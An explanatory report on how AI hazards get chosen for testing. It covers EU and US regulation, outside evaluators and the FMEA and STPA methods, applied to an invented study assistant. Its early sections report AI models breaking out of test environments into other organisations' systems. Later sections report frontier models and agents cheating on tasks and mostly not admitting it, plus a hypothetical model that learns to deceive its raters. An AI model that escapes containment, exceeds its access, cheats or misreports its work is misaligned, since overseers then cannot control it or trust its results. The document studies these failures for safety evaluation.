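A legal duty to test adds little if nobody enforces it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But its evaluation unit had only 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had supported a proposal for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

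The first serious cases concern models that broke into other organisations' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's (2026) *'AI must remain under human direction'*, which cites Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

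The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies to both incidents. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" built around the moment when a company places something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before that moment.

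The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess systemic risk applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bloomberg's sources suggested applying this duty to the break-ins by treating them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Signatories to the Code also promise to assess risk continuously during development, although a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it.

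The Commission's position looks stronger for a model that is already on sale or is later sold than for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory, because a developer can't properly assess a product without covering its development. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. In these cases, a test that was meant to be sealed off did reach the real world, but the Act's definition of real-world testing is written for deliberate trials.

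If the lawyers who favour the exemption are right, the EU can make a developer assess loss of control before selling a model, but can do little under this Act if control fails during the assessment. Even where a duty exists, the AI Office depends on developers for information. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

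### Three American proposals

The US Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but in early December 2026 it had three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing and how much choice the tester has.

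Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organisations evaluate the models. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers and developers would probably still largely decide which hazards matter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Whatever the regulator required for approval would become the minimum list.

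The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models against government standards before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. This would fill the gap that the research exemption may leave in Europe. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a list fixed in a standard could be out of date by then.

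The federal arrangements are voluntary for now. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired by the developer may also check only whether the company followed its own framework. Such an audit can find broken promises, but it will miss any hazard the framework leaves out unless the contract lets the auditor question the framework's scope.

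### How a change of remit changes the tests

Government institutes do their own testing, within limits set by their remits rather than by a developer's list. The British and American institutes both changed their remits in 2025, and the changes had more to do with politics than with any discovery about AI.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's original plan had included societal harms. Nobody had shown that models had become fairer since then, but anyone who relied on the institute for evidence about bias now had to look elsewhere.

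The institute's security remit still lets it test for hazards that are not crimes. In July 2026 it published tests of whether five frontier models cheat on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most did not admit it when asked. Testing this propensity complements measuring capability, because cheating can make a capability score meaningless.

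In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and malign influence. That September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation measured the models' skills, their security and how often they repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party.

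No major American developer includes that hazard on its list of catastrophic risks. CAISI tested for it because its remit covers foreign influence, and ran American models on the same questions for comparison. But its remit gave it no similar reason to write questions about misleading narratives that favour the American government. An institute in another country might well have started with those questions.

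It is hard to establish what the US government now tests for before a model's release. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. Secrecy is plausibly justified where a test reveals how to build a weapon, but it also means that a company like the one behind the study assistant can learn nothing from hearing that a model passed, because the company doesn't know what the tests covered.

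### Who pays outside evaluators and who lets them in

Independent evaluators can in principle test for anything, but money and access limit them, and the developer often supplies one or both.

METR depended on donations as of 2025. It took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepted free model access and computing credits. Gray Swan, a startup, sells security products and services, and AI developers have helped fund some of the competitions where it collects attacks on models. The auditors under the White House accord will work for the companies they audit. Financial dependence is a reason to ask who chose the questions, though it doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

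What outsiders can access limits the list more directly. Anyone can test a released model with an account or download an open-weight one. But only the developer can provide an unreleased model, a version without refusals, or records of how its staff use a model. Hazards that arise inside the company are therefore the hardest for outsiders to investigate, even though the 2026 break-ins began there.

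The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer can skip outside testing for a risk if it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception may matter a good deal while there are few qualified evaluators. The evaluators test for the systemic risks that the developer has identified, rather than drawing up their own list.

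### What outsiders test that developers leave out

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, in December 2026. It covers nine risk areas with 17 benchmarks and has a report on each of 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests and run them on new releases. They promise to publish every result, which removes one kind of selection, since a developer can leave an embarrassing score out of a system card.

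The tracker's benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons overlap with what developers already test. A TechCrunch report, which appeared in Ukrainian as *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), mentions less familiar tests for ideological bias, for manipulative design tricks known as dark patterns, and for models that generate more text than the task needs. None of these harms would come close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but they may matter a great deal to a business that pays by the word or sells to teenagers.

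Giving different developers' models the same test also allows comparisons that developers' own reports rarely support. In Gray Swan's test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A buyer can reasonably act on the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is less reliable because each figure averages only 25 scenarios and another set might reverse the order. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't leak into training data, which means outsiders can't check whether the scenarios resemble their own use.

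The tracker has gaps too. Its weapons benchmarks cover 54 models, but its cheating benchmark covers only 20. When Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was the newest entry, its page showed eight evaluation results, although the tracker has 17 benchmarks. A reader who saw only the front page could easily assume that Gray Swan had tested every model on every benchmark.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies largely on what they disclose. One of its indicators covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. In the July 2025 edition, only three of the seven companies graded (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The index also found that companies rarely explained how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure.

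Those grades are more than a year old, but the index covers developers' own practices, which Gray Swan's approach misses. A buyer can learn from the tracker that a model behaves badly, but has to look at the developer's practices to learn whether the developer would have noticed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also learn what to test from people inside the companies, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned such contact. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

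The researchers dispute that and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a message can break a confidentiality rule and still help an evaluator ask a better question. A company has good reasons to control what information gets out, including security and its customers' privacy. But if employees think an unapproved conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will hear mainly about the hazards the company has already decided to discuss.

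## Listing hazards part by part with FMEA

The company behind the study assistant has to write its own list of hazards, because the lists in developers' frameworks and laws leave out many of the hazards that matter most to a school. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest methods for doing this. An analyst divides a system into parts and asks how each part could fail, what would happen if it did, and whether anyone would notice in time.

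American engineers developed the method for military equipment, and accounts of when they began range from the 1940s to the early 1960s. A professional society published a version for aerospace in 1967, and a military standard for ships followed in 1974. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), known as MIL-STD-1629A, extended the method to all kinds of military equipment. A catalogue entry for *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980) dates the standard's withdrawal to August 1998, but the method is still widely used. AIAG (2019), an American car industry association, calls it the industry's most commonly used method of risk analysis.

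According to the opening of the 1980 standard, FMEA had done little to improve designs, mainly because engineers carried it out too late or without enough contact with the designers. A company choosing tests can also write its FMEA too late, after it has fixed the test list and the budget.

### The procedure

Versions of FMEA differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps.

1. Divide the system into parts, functions or steps, and write down what each is supposed to do. The study assistant's parts are its language model, memory, filter and hand-off. The monthly update is a step rather than a part, but it can fail too, so it belongs on the list.

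2. List the ways each part could fail, which are its failure modes. The military standard supplies prompts for this. A part may act too early, fail to act when it should, act only intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or produce poor output. Applied to the hand-off, these prompts suggest an alert about a pupil who was joking, no alert at all, an alert on some evenings only, alerts that continue after a helper has stepped in, an alert that gets lost on the way, and an alert without the pupil's name.

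3. Find the likely causes of each failure mode. There may be several, and each may need its own remedy.

4. Trace the effects outward from the part to the whole system. If an alert gets lost, the helpers' queue stays empty, the assistant tells the pupil that someone is coming, and a pupil in danger waits for help that never arrives.

5. Record how the company would currently detect the failure, if it would.

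6. Score each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, and use the scores to decide which to deal with first.

7. Assign an action to a named person with a deadline, and check later that it worked. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a summary of the car industry's current handbook by a German industry body, includes that check in the procedure.

Under the military standard, analysts treat each failure as the only one in the system, unless it would go undetected. In that case, they must also consider what happens when a second failure follows it. The standard also requires them to list everything they left out of the analysis, with reasons. Published sets of AI tests rarely include such a list.

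### An FMEA for the study assistant

The 1980 standard sorts failures into four categories of severity, from "minor" to "catastrophic". Car makers instead score severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) from 1 to 10, and the table below uses their method. The rows and scores are invented.

On the company's scales, a severity of 9 is a serious injury, 7 is a leak of private information, 4 is lost marks and 2 is a few lost minutes. An occurrence of 8 means the failure happens to some pupil every day, and 3 means a few times a year. The detection score is higher for failures that are harder to catch. A score of 1 means the company would almost certainly catch the failure before it did harm, and 10 means it has no way to catch it. The last column is the risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D.

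| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing detection | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Teaches a wrong method in maths | Model guesses fluently | Pupil learns the error and loses marks | Accuracy test checks final answers, not the working | 4 | 8 | 7 | 224 |
| Hand-off | Evening alert reaches an empty queue | Gap in the helpers' rota | Pupil in danger gets no help | Staff read the queue next morning | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
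| Filter | Passes a misspelt request for self-harm methods | Filter learned from standard spelling | Pupil gets the methods and is injured | Staff read a weekly sample of chats | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 |
| Monthly update | Hand-off software can't read the new model's alerts | Nobody tested the two together | No alerts reach helpers | Helpers notice an unusually quiet week | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 |
| Memory | Saves one pupil's notes under another's name | Two pupils share a tablet | Classmate sees private notes | Pupils complain | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
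| Filter | Blocks a harmless biology question | Crude word list | Pupil loses a few minutes | Log of blocked messages | 2 | 8 | 3 | 48 |

The hazard in the update row is easy to miss without this kind of analysis. If the company's existing alert test checks the model's output but not the helpers' queue, the new model can pass it even if no alerts reach the queue.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

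By RPN, the wrong maths method (224) comes before the empty queue (216), although the empty queue could leave a pupil seriously injured.

The scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. Severity 8 is worse than severity 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as weight or money. When ordinal scores are multiplied, a small change to the scale can change the ranking. If the company had labelled serious injury 10 instead of 9, the empty queue would have scored 240 and moved to the top, although the product had not changed.

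Occurrence scores understate even larger differences. One traditional scale defines 8 as a failure in one case out of 8, and 3 as one in 15,000. A failure that scores 8 is therefore nearly 1,900 times as common as one that scores 3, but the formula gives it less than three times the weight. If bad maths teaching is common enough to deserve the money first, the order in the table could even be right, but the RPN is not evidence for or against it.

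The formula can also give very different problems the same number, because it can produce only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000. In Wheeler's example, a dangerous fault in one car in three and a cosmetic fault in one car in three both have an RPN of 360. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that the same small change in a rating can affect some RPNs more than others. In the study assistant's table, one more point of occurrence would add 72 to the score for the empty queue but only 28 to the score for the maths error.

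Wheeler suggests writing the three scores side by side instead of multiplying them, with severity first. The empty queue becomes 938 and the maths error 487, so the more severe failure ranks higher. But the other two scores then matter only when failures tie on severity. A reader objected in the article's comments that 811 would outrank 799, so a problem that almost never happens and is easy to catch would come before a slightly less severe one that happens constantly and goes unnoticed.

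According to Quality Digest (2020), car makers' older manual already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. This rule gave them some protection from the formula's worst results, which a company lacks if it borrows the formula without the rule.

### Action Priority

In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority. The team still gives three scores but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, describe how the table works. It gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection, and has three possible results:

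- **High:** the team must improve prevention or detection, or document why the existing measures are adequate.
- **Medium:** the team should do one of these things.
- **Low:** the team may make improvements if it wishes.

These results can differ greatly from the RPN. A failure with scores of 9, 6 and 1 has an RPN of 54 but a High priority, while one with scores of 6, 7 and 10 has an RPN of 420 but a Medium priority.

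For the study assistant, the empty queue, the misspelt request and the maths error are all High priority. The unreadable alerts and the misfiled notes are Medium, and the blocked biology question is Low. The empty queue now ranks equal to the maths error instead of below it. The unreadable alerts still rank below the maths error, even though they could leave a pupil seriously injured. The handbook partly makes up for this by recommending that management review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and a High or Medium priority.

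Action Priority avoids the bad arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what priority each combination of scores deserves. The handbook's priorities were chosen for cars. A company that sells to teenagers might reasonably decide to test for any failure with a severity of 9, however rare it seems.

### Uses on AI systems

The 1980 standard explicitly excludes software. Engineers later adapted FMEA to software, and around 2020 researchers proposed using it in companies' internal audits of algorithms, but adoption was slow. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) still counted the version that ranks failures by criticality among the methods that were uncommon or entirely new in AI.

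Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt FMEA to AI agents in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Their "AI-FMEA" lists 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. Some also occur in ordinary software, such as a tool that times out. Others are specific to AI, such as "zombie memory", in which an agent keeps reusing stale notes, and a test environment that fails to contain the agent under test. The list can help a company find hazards, but it has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection, so the company needs another way to decide which hazards to test first.

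Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used FMEA differently, to sort the alarms from a running system. Their AI system carried out an accounting check on 120 bundles of synthetic documents, some with planted errors, in 220 runs. Fixed rules based on severity sent 243 findings to human investigators and 10,210 to automatic tracking. The monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's stages fitted together obscured the difference. This was one early system with known defects, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a reason to test the connections between parts before putting much effort into measuring the accuracy of answers.

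A company can also ask a language model to draft the FMEA. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such attempts, concludes that language models speed up the writing and can suggest new failure modes. But the scores they assign are inconsistent, so people have to check them.

### Where the method breaks for AI

FMEA defines failure as a departure from what a part is supposed to do, so the analyst needs a list of each part's functions. That list is short for a brake, but a general-purpose language model has no complete list because its users keep finding new uses for it. The study assistant's company might write "answers homework questions" and analyse that function thoroughly, while pupils ask the assistant about break-ups, diets and whether to tell a parent something. The company can add these functions as it learns of them, but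 it can't know when the list is complete. Dividing the model into smaller parts doesn't help much either because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, people did not assemble it from components they designed and can interpret one by one.

Occurrence scores are another weak point. A car maker can often estimate how frequently a part fails from years of warranty claims, but a company with a new AI product has little data to use. Pan and colleagues stress that a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate unless someone also records how much people used the system. Twelve complaints in a month could mean that the assistant fails often, or that it fails rarely but handled a million conversations.

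For rare and grave failures, a guess about occurrence can decide the result. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that learns in training to deceive the people who rate its answers. They call the severity catastrophic, the occurrence "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection extremely low, and conclude that such an extreme score justifies significant investment. On the car industry's scales, that conclusion depends on whether the analyst translates "low but non-zero" as an occurrence of 1 or 2, and nobody has data that would settle which is correct. An occurrence of 1 gives an RPN of 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, less than half the score for bad maths teaching, and an Action Priority of Low. An occurrence of 2 raises the Action Priority to High.

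For the study assistant, the most important objection to FMEA is that people can be harmed when no part has failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no component seems to have failed in isolation.

The study assistant's memory problem is similar. The memory, the filter and the model each did their job as an FMEA would define it, but together they encouraged a pupil's disordered eating. An analyst could fit this into the table by giving the memory another function, "carries warning signs forward", and listing the lack of that function as a failure. But the analyst would first have to think of the hazard, which is what the method is supposed to help with. STPA starts by looking for hazards in how the parts direct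 and inform one another.

### What FMEA is still good for

Much of an AI product consists of conventional parts with a clear function, and FMEA suits these parts well. The study assistant's login system, message queue and rota each have a correct way to work, as do the tools that an agent calls and the data pipelines that feed a model.

Some evidence suggests that these ordinary parts cause much of the trouble. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures of AI agents from public bug reports and code changes on GitHub, and 397 from research papers. The papers focused on planning and reasoning, but the GitHub failures were mostly in tools, connections to other software, infrastructure and carrying out tasks. Li and colleagues caution that the difference may reflect what people notice and report. This probably matters a good deal, because a failed connection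 produces an error message, which makes it easier to notice than a chatbot's bad influence on a pupil. The GitHub records are therefore stronger evidence that agents have many ordinary faults than that other kinds of failure are rare.

FMEA also leads fairly directly to tests. *J1739* (2021), published by SAE International for the car industry, covers how the results of a design FMEA feed into plans for testing the product. The detection column is a good place to start, because a high score there often means a test or monitor is missing.

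An FMEA mostly leads to a few kinds of test. One kind gives a single part difficult inputs, such as sending the filter 500 misspelt requests. Another tests two parts together. For example, the company could connect the new model to the real hand-off software, send the model scripted messages from pupils in danger, and count the alerts that arrive in the queue.

A third kind is fault injection, or breaking something on purpose to see whether the rest of the system handles the fault. Pan and colleagues suggest injecting crashes, missing outputs, wrong values and corrupted memory. For the hand-off, the company could leave the rota empty at nine in the evening, send a test alert, and see whether anyone's phone rings. This test doesn't depend on the estimate of how often the rota has gaps, which is the weakest number in the table.

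FMEA also helps the company decide which tests to repeat after each monthly update, since Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the parts that a change affects. A new model affects parts such as the maths teaching and the alerts. The test for shared tablets can wait, because a new model doesn't change how pupils log in.

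## Listing hazards from control and feedback with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards by examining who or what controls each part of a system and whether they have the information to do so safely. It suits problems like the one with the study assistant's memory, where every part works as intended but a pupil is still harmed. The analyst starts from the outcomes to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them, so the analyst doesn't need a complete list of what the language model is supposed to do.

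STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed in the early 2000s. According to STAMP, losses happen when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks, but also because someone gives the wrong instruction, gives the right one too late, or makes a sensible decision based on bad information.

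### Accidents in which nothing broke

Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected with sensors on the landing legs. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but it wasn't in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors, engines and software all worked as designed.

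A less dramatic example shows why feedback matters. Pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator at an Austrian university, though the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and for longer. Adding the missing cue was a better solution than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots. Leveson and Thomas chose these cases to make their point, so the cases show that such accidents happen, but not how often.

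In STPA, a controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions to achieve a goal. The instructions it gives are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. Its understanding of what it controls is called its process model, and many accidents begin when that model is wrong. Control can be indirect, as when a manager sets priorities or a regulator sets rules. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be the controller or what is controlled. They add that hazards can arise even if every AI in the system operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

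### Step 1: losses and hazards

The first step is to ask the people with a stake in the system what they value, and to write down the loss of each of those things. For the study assistant, the list might begin like this:

- **L1:** A pupil is injured or dies.
- **L2:** A pupil's private information leaks.
- **L3:** A pupil comes to depend on the assistant for emotional support and withdraws from other people.

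The analyst then lists the states of the whole system that could lead to these losses, and links each hazard to its losses:

- **H1:** A pupil is in danger and no human helper knows [L1].
- **H2:** Someone else can read a pupil's notes [L2].
- **H3:** The assistant encourages pupils to turn to it instead of to people [L1, L3].

Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards and not naming individual parts of the system, because naming a part too early narrows the search for causes. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard. For example, "The assistant gives unsafe advice" doesn't specify what the company has to prevent.

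L3 is a kind of loss that an aircraft engineer would not expect to see on the list. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found that AI systems needed a broader idea of loss than STPA's usual applications. Besides injuries, they listed performance losses, such as wasted time, and what they call sociotechnical losses, such as a patient's loss of privacy or autonomy. People disagree about what counts as a sociotechnical loss. For example, the study assistant's sales team may see a pupil who chats every night as a satisfied customer, but the pupil's parents may disagree.

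Whoever lists the losses is therefore applying a selection rule. If the company consults only its engineers and lawyers, L3 may be left out, and analysts will then concentrate on other losses in the later steps. STPA offers some protection against this, because an analyst who later finds a harmful decision that matches no hazard is supposed to go back and add the missing hazard.

Finally, the analyst turns each hazard into a constraint that rules it out. H1 becomes "When a pupil is in danger, a human helper must know." A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, for example "If no helper has responded within ten minutes, the company must contact the school."

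### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, placing those with the most authority at the top. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. For the study assistant, the same information fits in a table.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | The language model | Issue a new version, retire an old one | Sales, test scores, customers' complaints |
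| Release manager | The version that pupils use | Approve, delay or withdraw an update | Maths accuracy, filter tests, pupils' ratings, hours of use |
| Assistant | The conversation | Answer, encourage, refuse, alert a helper | The current message, short notes from earlier sessions |
| Human helper | Help for a pupil in danger | Take over the conversation, call the school | Alerts in the queue |
| School | Pupils' use of the assistant | Require, limit or stop its use | Marks, teachers' impressions |

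It isn't always obvious who controls whom. A pilot who declares an emergency gets an immediate response from air traffic control but has no authority over it, so the declaration is feedback. A pupil's cry for help is feedback for the same reason. Roles can also change with the setting. One of the systems that Rismani and colleagues studied warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It is supposed to advise them, but if a hospital makes its use compulsory, it constrains their decisions and becomes a controller. The study assistant would also become a controller if a teacher told pupils to follow the revision timetables it gave them.

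An arrow means only that someone can send an instruction or information, not that anyone obeys the instruction or that the information is right.

To check the feedback, the analyst takes each controller's responsibility, works out what the controller has to know to fulfil it, and looks for a source of that knowledge. The release manager is responsible for keeping out updates that would harm pupils. To prevent H3, the manager has to know whether pupils depend more on the new version than on the old one, and nothing in the feedback measures that. The only number likely to change if pupils became dependent is hours of use, which would probably rise. Hours would also rise if the homework help improved, so the manager could mistake growing dependence for an improvement.

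Leveson and Thomas report that when they analyse organisations, they can sometimes see from the diagram alone that a manager is trying to control something without any feedback about it.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, may give it when it does harm, may give it too early, too late or out of order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long. Here are three of the study assistant's control actions.

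| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release manager approves an update | Holds back an update that repairs the hand-off [H1] | Approves an update that makes pupils more dependent [H3] | Approves an update before the helpers' software can read its alerts [H1] | Not applicable |
| Assistant encourages a pupil to stick to a plan | No hazard found | Encourages a pupil whose plan involves skipping meals [H1] | Encourages a pupil before finding out what the plan involves [H1] | Keeps encouraging a pupil who has started to feel faint [H1] |
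| Assistant alerts a helper | Sends no alert when several sessions together indicate danger [H1] | Sends an alert with another pupil's name and notes [H1, H2] | Sends the alert after the helpers have gone home [H1] | Stops repeating the alert before anyone has answered [H1] |

A full entry names the controller, the type of error, the control action, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances matter most because very few control actions are dangerous in all circumstances. They should describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. "The manager approves an update that makes pupils more dependent" is a good entry. "The manager approves an update, wrongly believing it is harmless" includes one possible cause, so the analyst might overlook a manager who knows about the harm and approves the update anyway.

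Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is plausible for the categories themselves, because an instruction is either absent or present, and a present one can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the categories don't guarantee that an analyst will consider every relevant circumstance. An analyst who never thinks about meals will leave the dangerous encouragement out of the table, even though every column will have an entry.

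The analyst records an unsafe control action even if a safeguard already exists. For example, the company may have a procedure for checking the helpers' software before each release, but the mistimed approval stays in the table because the procedure might fail.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

The last and most open-ended step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen and how a correct instruction could have no effect. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) introduced a more formal structure for this step, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers look for gaps.

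Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach this structure with an example from Google that closely resembles the release manager's job. An engineer has to decide whether to withdraw a faulty software release and restore the previous version. The scenarios fall into four classes, according to where the trouble lies. For the release manager and the update that makes pupils more dependent, they might be:

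1. **The decision.** The feedback correctly shows that dependence has risen, but the manager approves the update because the company rewards punctual releases. In the Google example, the engineer sees the errors but leaves the faulty release in place because colleagues value speed.

2. **The feedback.** The manager would have refused but has no measure of dependence and takes the extra hours of use as a success. In the Google example, automated checks imitate customers' requests, but the fault affects a kind of request that the checks don't include. The study assistant's tests have the same weakness, because they all start with an empty memory.

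3. **The route from decision to product.** The manager refuses the update, but the model's developer switches every customer to the new version on a fixed date.

4. **The product's response.** The manager's refusal takes effect and pupils stay on the old model. However, the new model wrote notes about them during a trial, and those notes still shape the old model's answers. In the Google example, the old release needs a version of a database that no longer exists.

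Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes one at a time, such as "sensor fails" or "message delayed". Such a list is little more than an FMEA and misses how causes combine. A connected account works better, as the memory problem shows. The filter classifies the remark about skipping lunch as harmless, and the memory doesn't store it, so the later request for a strict timetable looks harmless too.

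The handbook lists the absence of necessary feedback as one of its standard causes. An analyst who uses this as a prompt will ask how the assistant could detect a danger that builds up over several weeks, and will find that it couldn't. The analyst still has to think of dangers that build up slowly, but that idea is much more general than "the memory drops a remark about lunch", so somebody is more likely to have it.

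### Three constraints and a test for each

An analyst can turn an unsafe control action around in the same way as a hazard, and the resulting constraint usually suggests a test.

*The assistant must alert a helper when a pupil's messages, taken together over several sessions, indicate danger.* To test this, the company could write four-session scripts for 200 imaginary pupils, run them with the memory switched on, and count the alerts that reach the helpers' queue. Some of the scripts should be harmless, such as one about a pupil who is training for a race and has real biology homework. If the assistant sends alerts about everyone, the helpers will soon stop paying attention to them.

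*The release manager must not approve an update without an acceptable result on a measure of emotional dependence.* This calls for a test of the organisation. During a busy month, a colleague could submit a realistic file for an imaginary update, with excellent scores for maths and the filter but a missing or bad result for dependence, to see whether the manager refuses it. Staff should know that these drills happen but not when. One refusal is weak evidence, so the company should repeat the drill when a deputy is in charge or a deadline is close.

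The second constraint also requires a measure the company doesn't have yet. It could survey pupils about whom they turn to when they are upset, but dependence may take months to develop and the model changes every month. By the time the survey results get worse, the version responsible may have been replaced. The company could give each update to a few schools well before the others and compare them, or it could update less often. Either option would have drawbacks, and testing the model alone would not have revealed that the company had to choose.

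*If an update increases dependence, the company must restore the previous version within three days of finding out.* To test this with a rehearsal, a colleague gives the staff on duty a made-up warning on a Friday evening and times them as they try to restore the old version on a copy of the product. They may discover that only the release manager, who is on holiday, can authorise it, or that the developer has retired the old model. In either case, the company fails the test even if the assistant has passed every evaluation of its answers.

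### What analysts have found with STPA on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis warning system, to an insulin pump whose software learns each patient's needs, and to image generators that artists use to plan videos. The four steps worked on all three, though the analysts had to adapt the first two. Several problems recurred. Teams often had no feedback from one another, so the people building a model could not consult those who had collected its data. Users misunderstood what the system could do. Retraining, updates and new uses changed a system faster than anyone revised its safeguards. The researchers consider this last type of scenario specific to AI.

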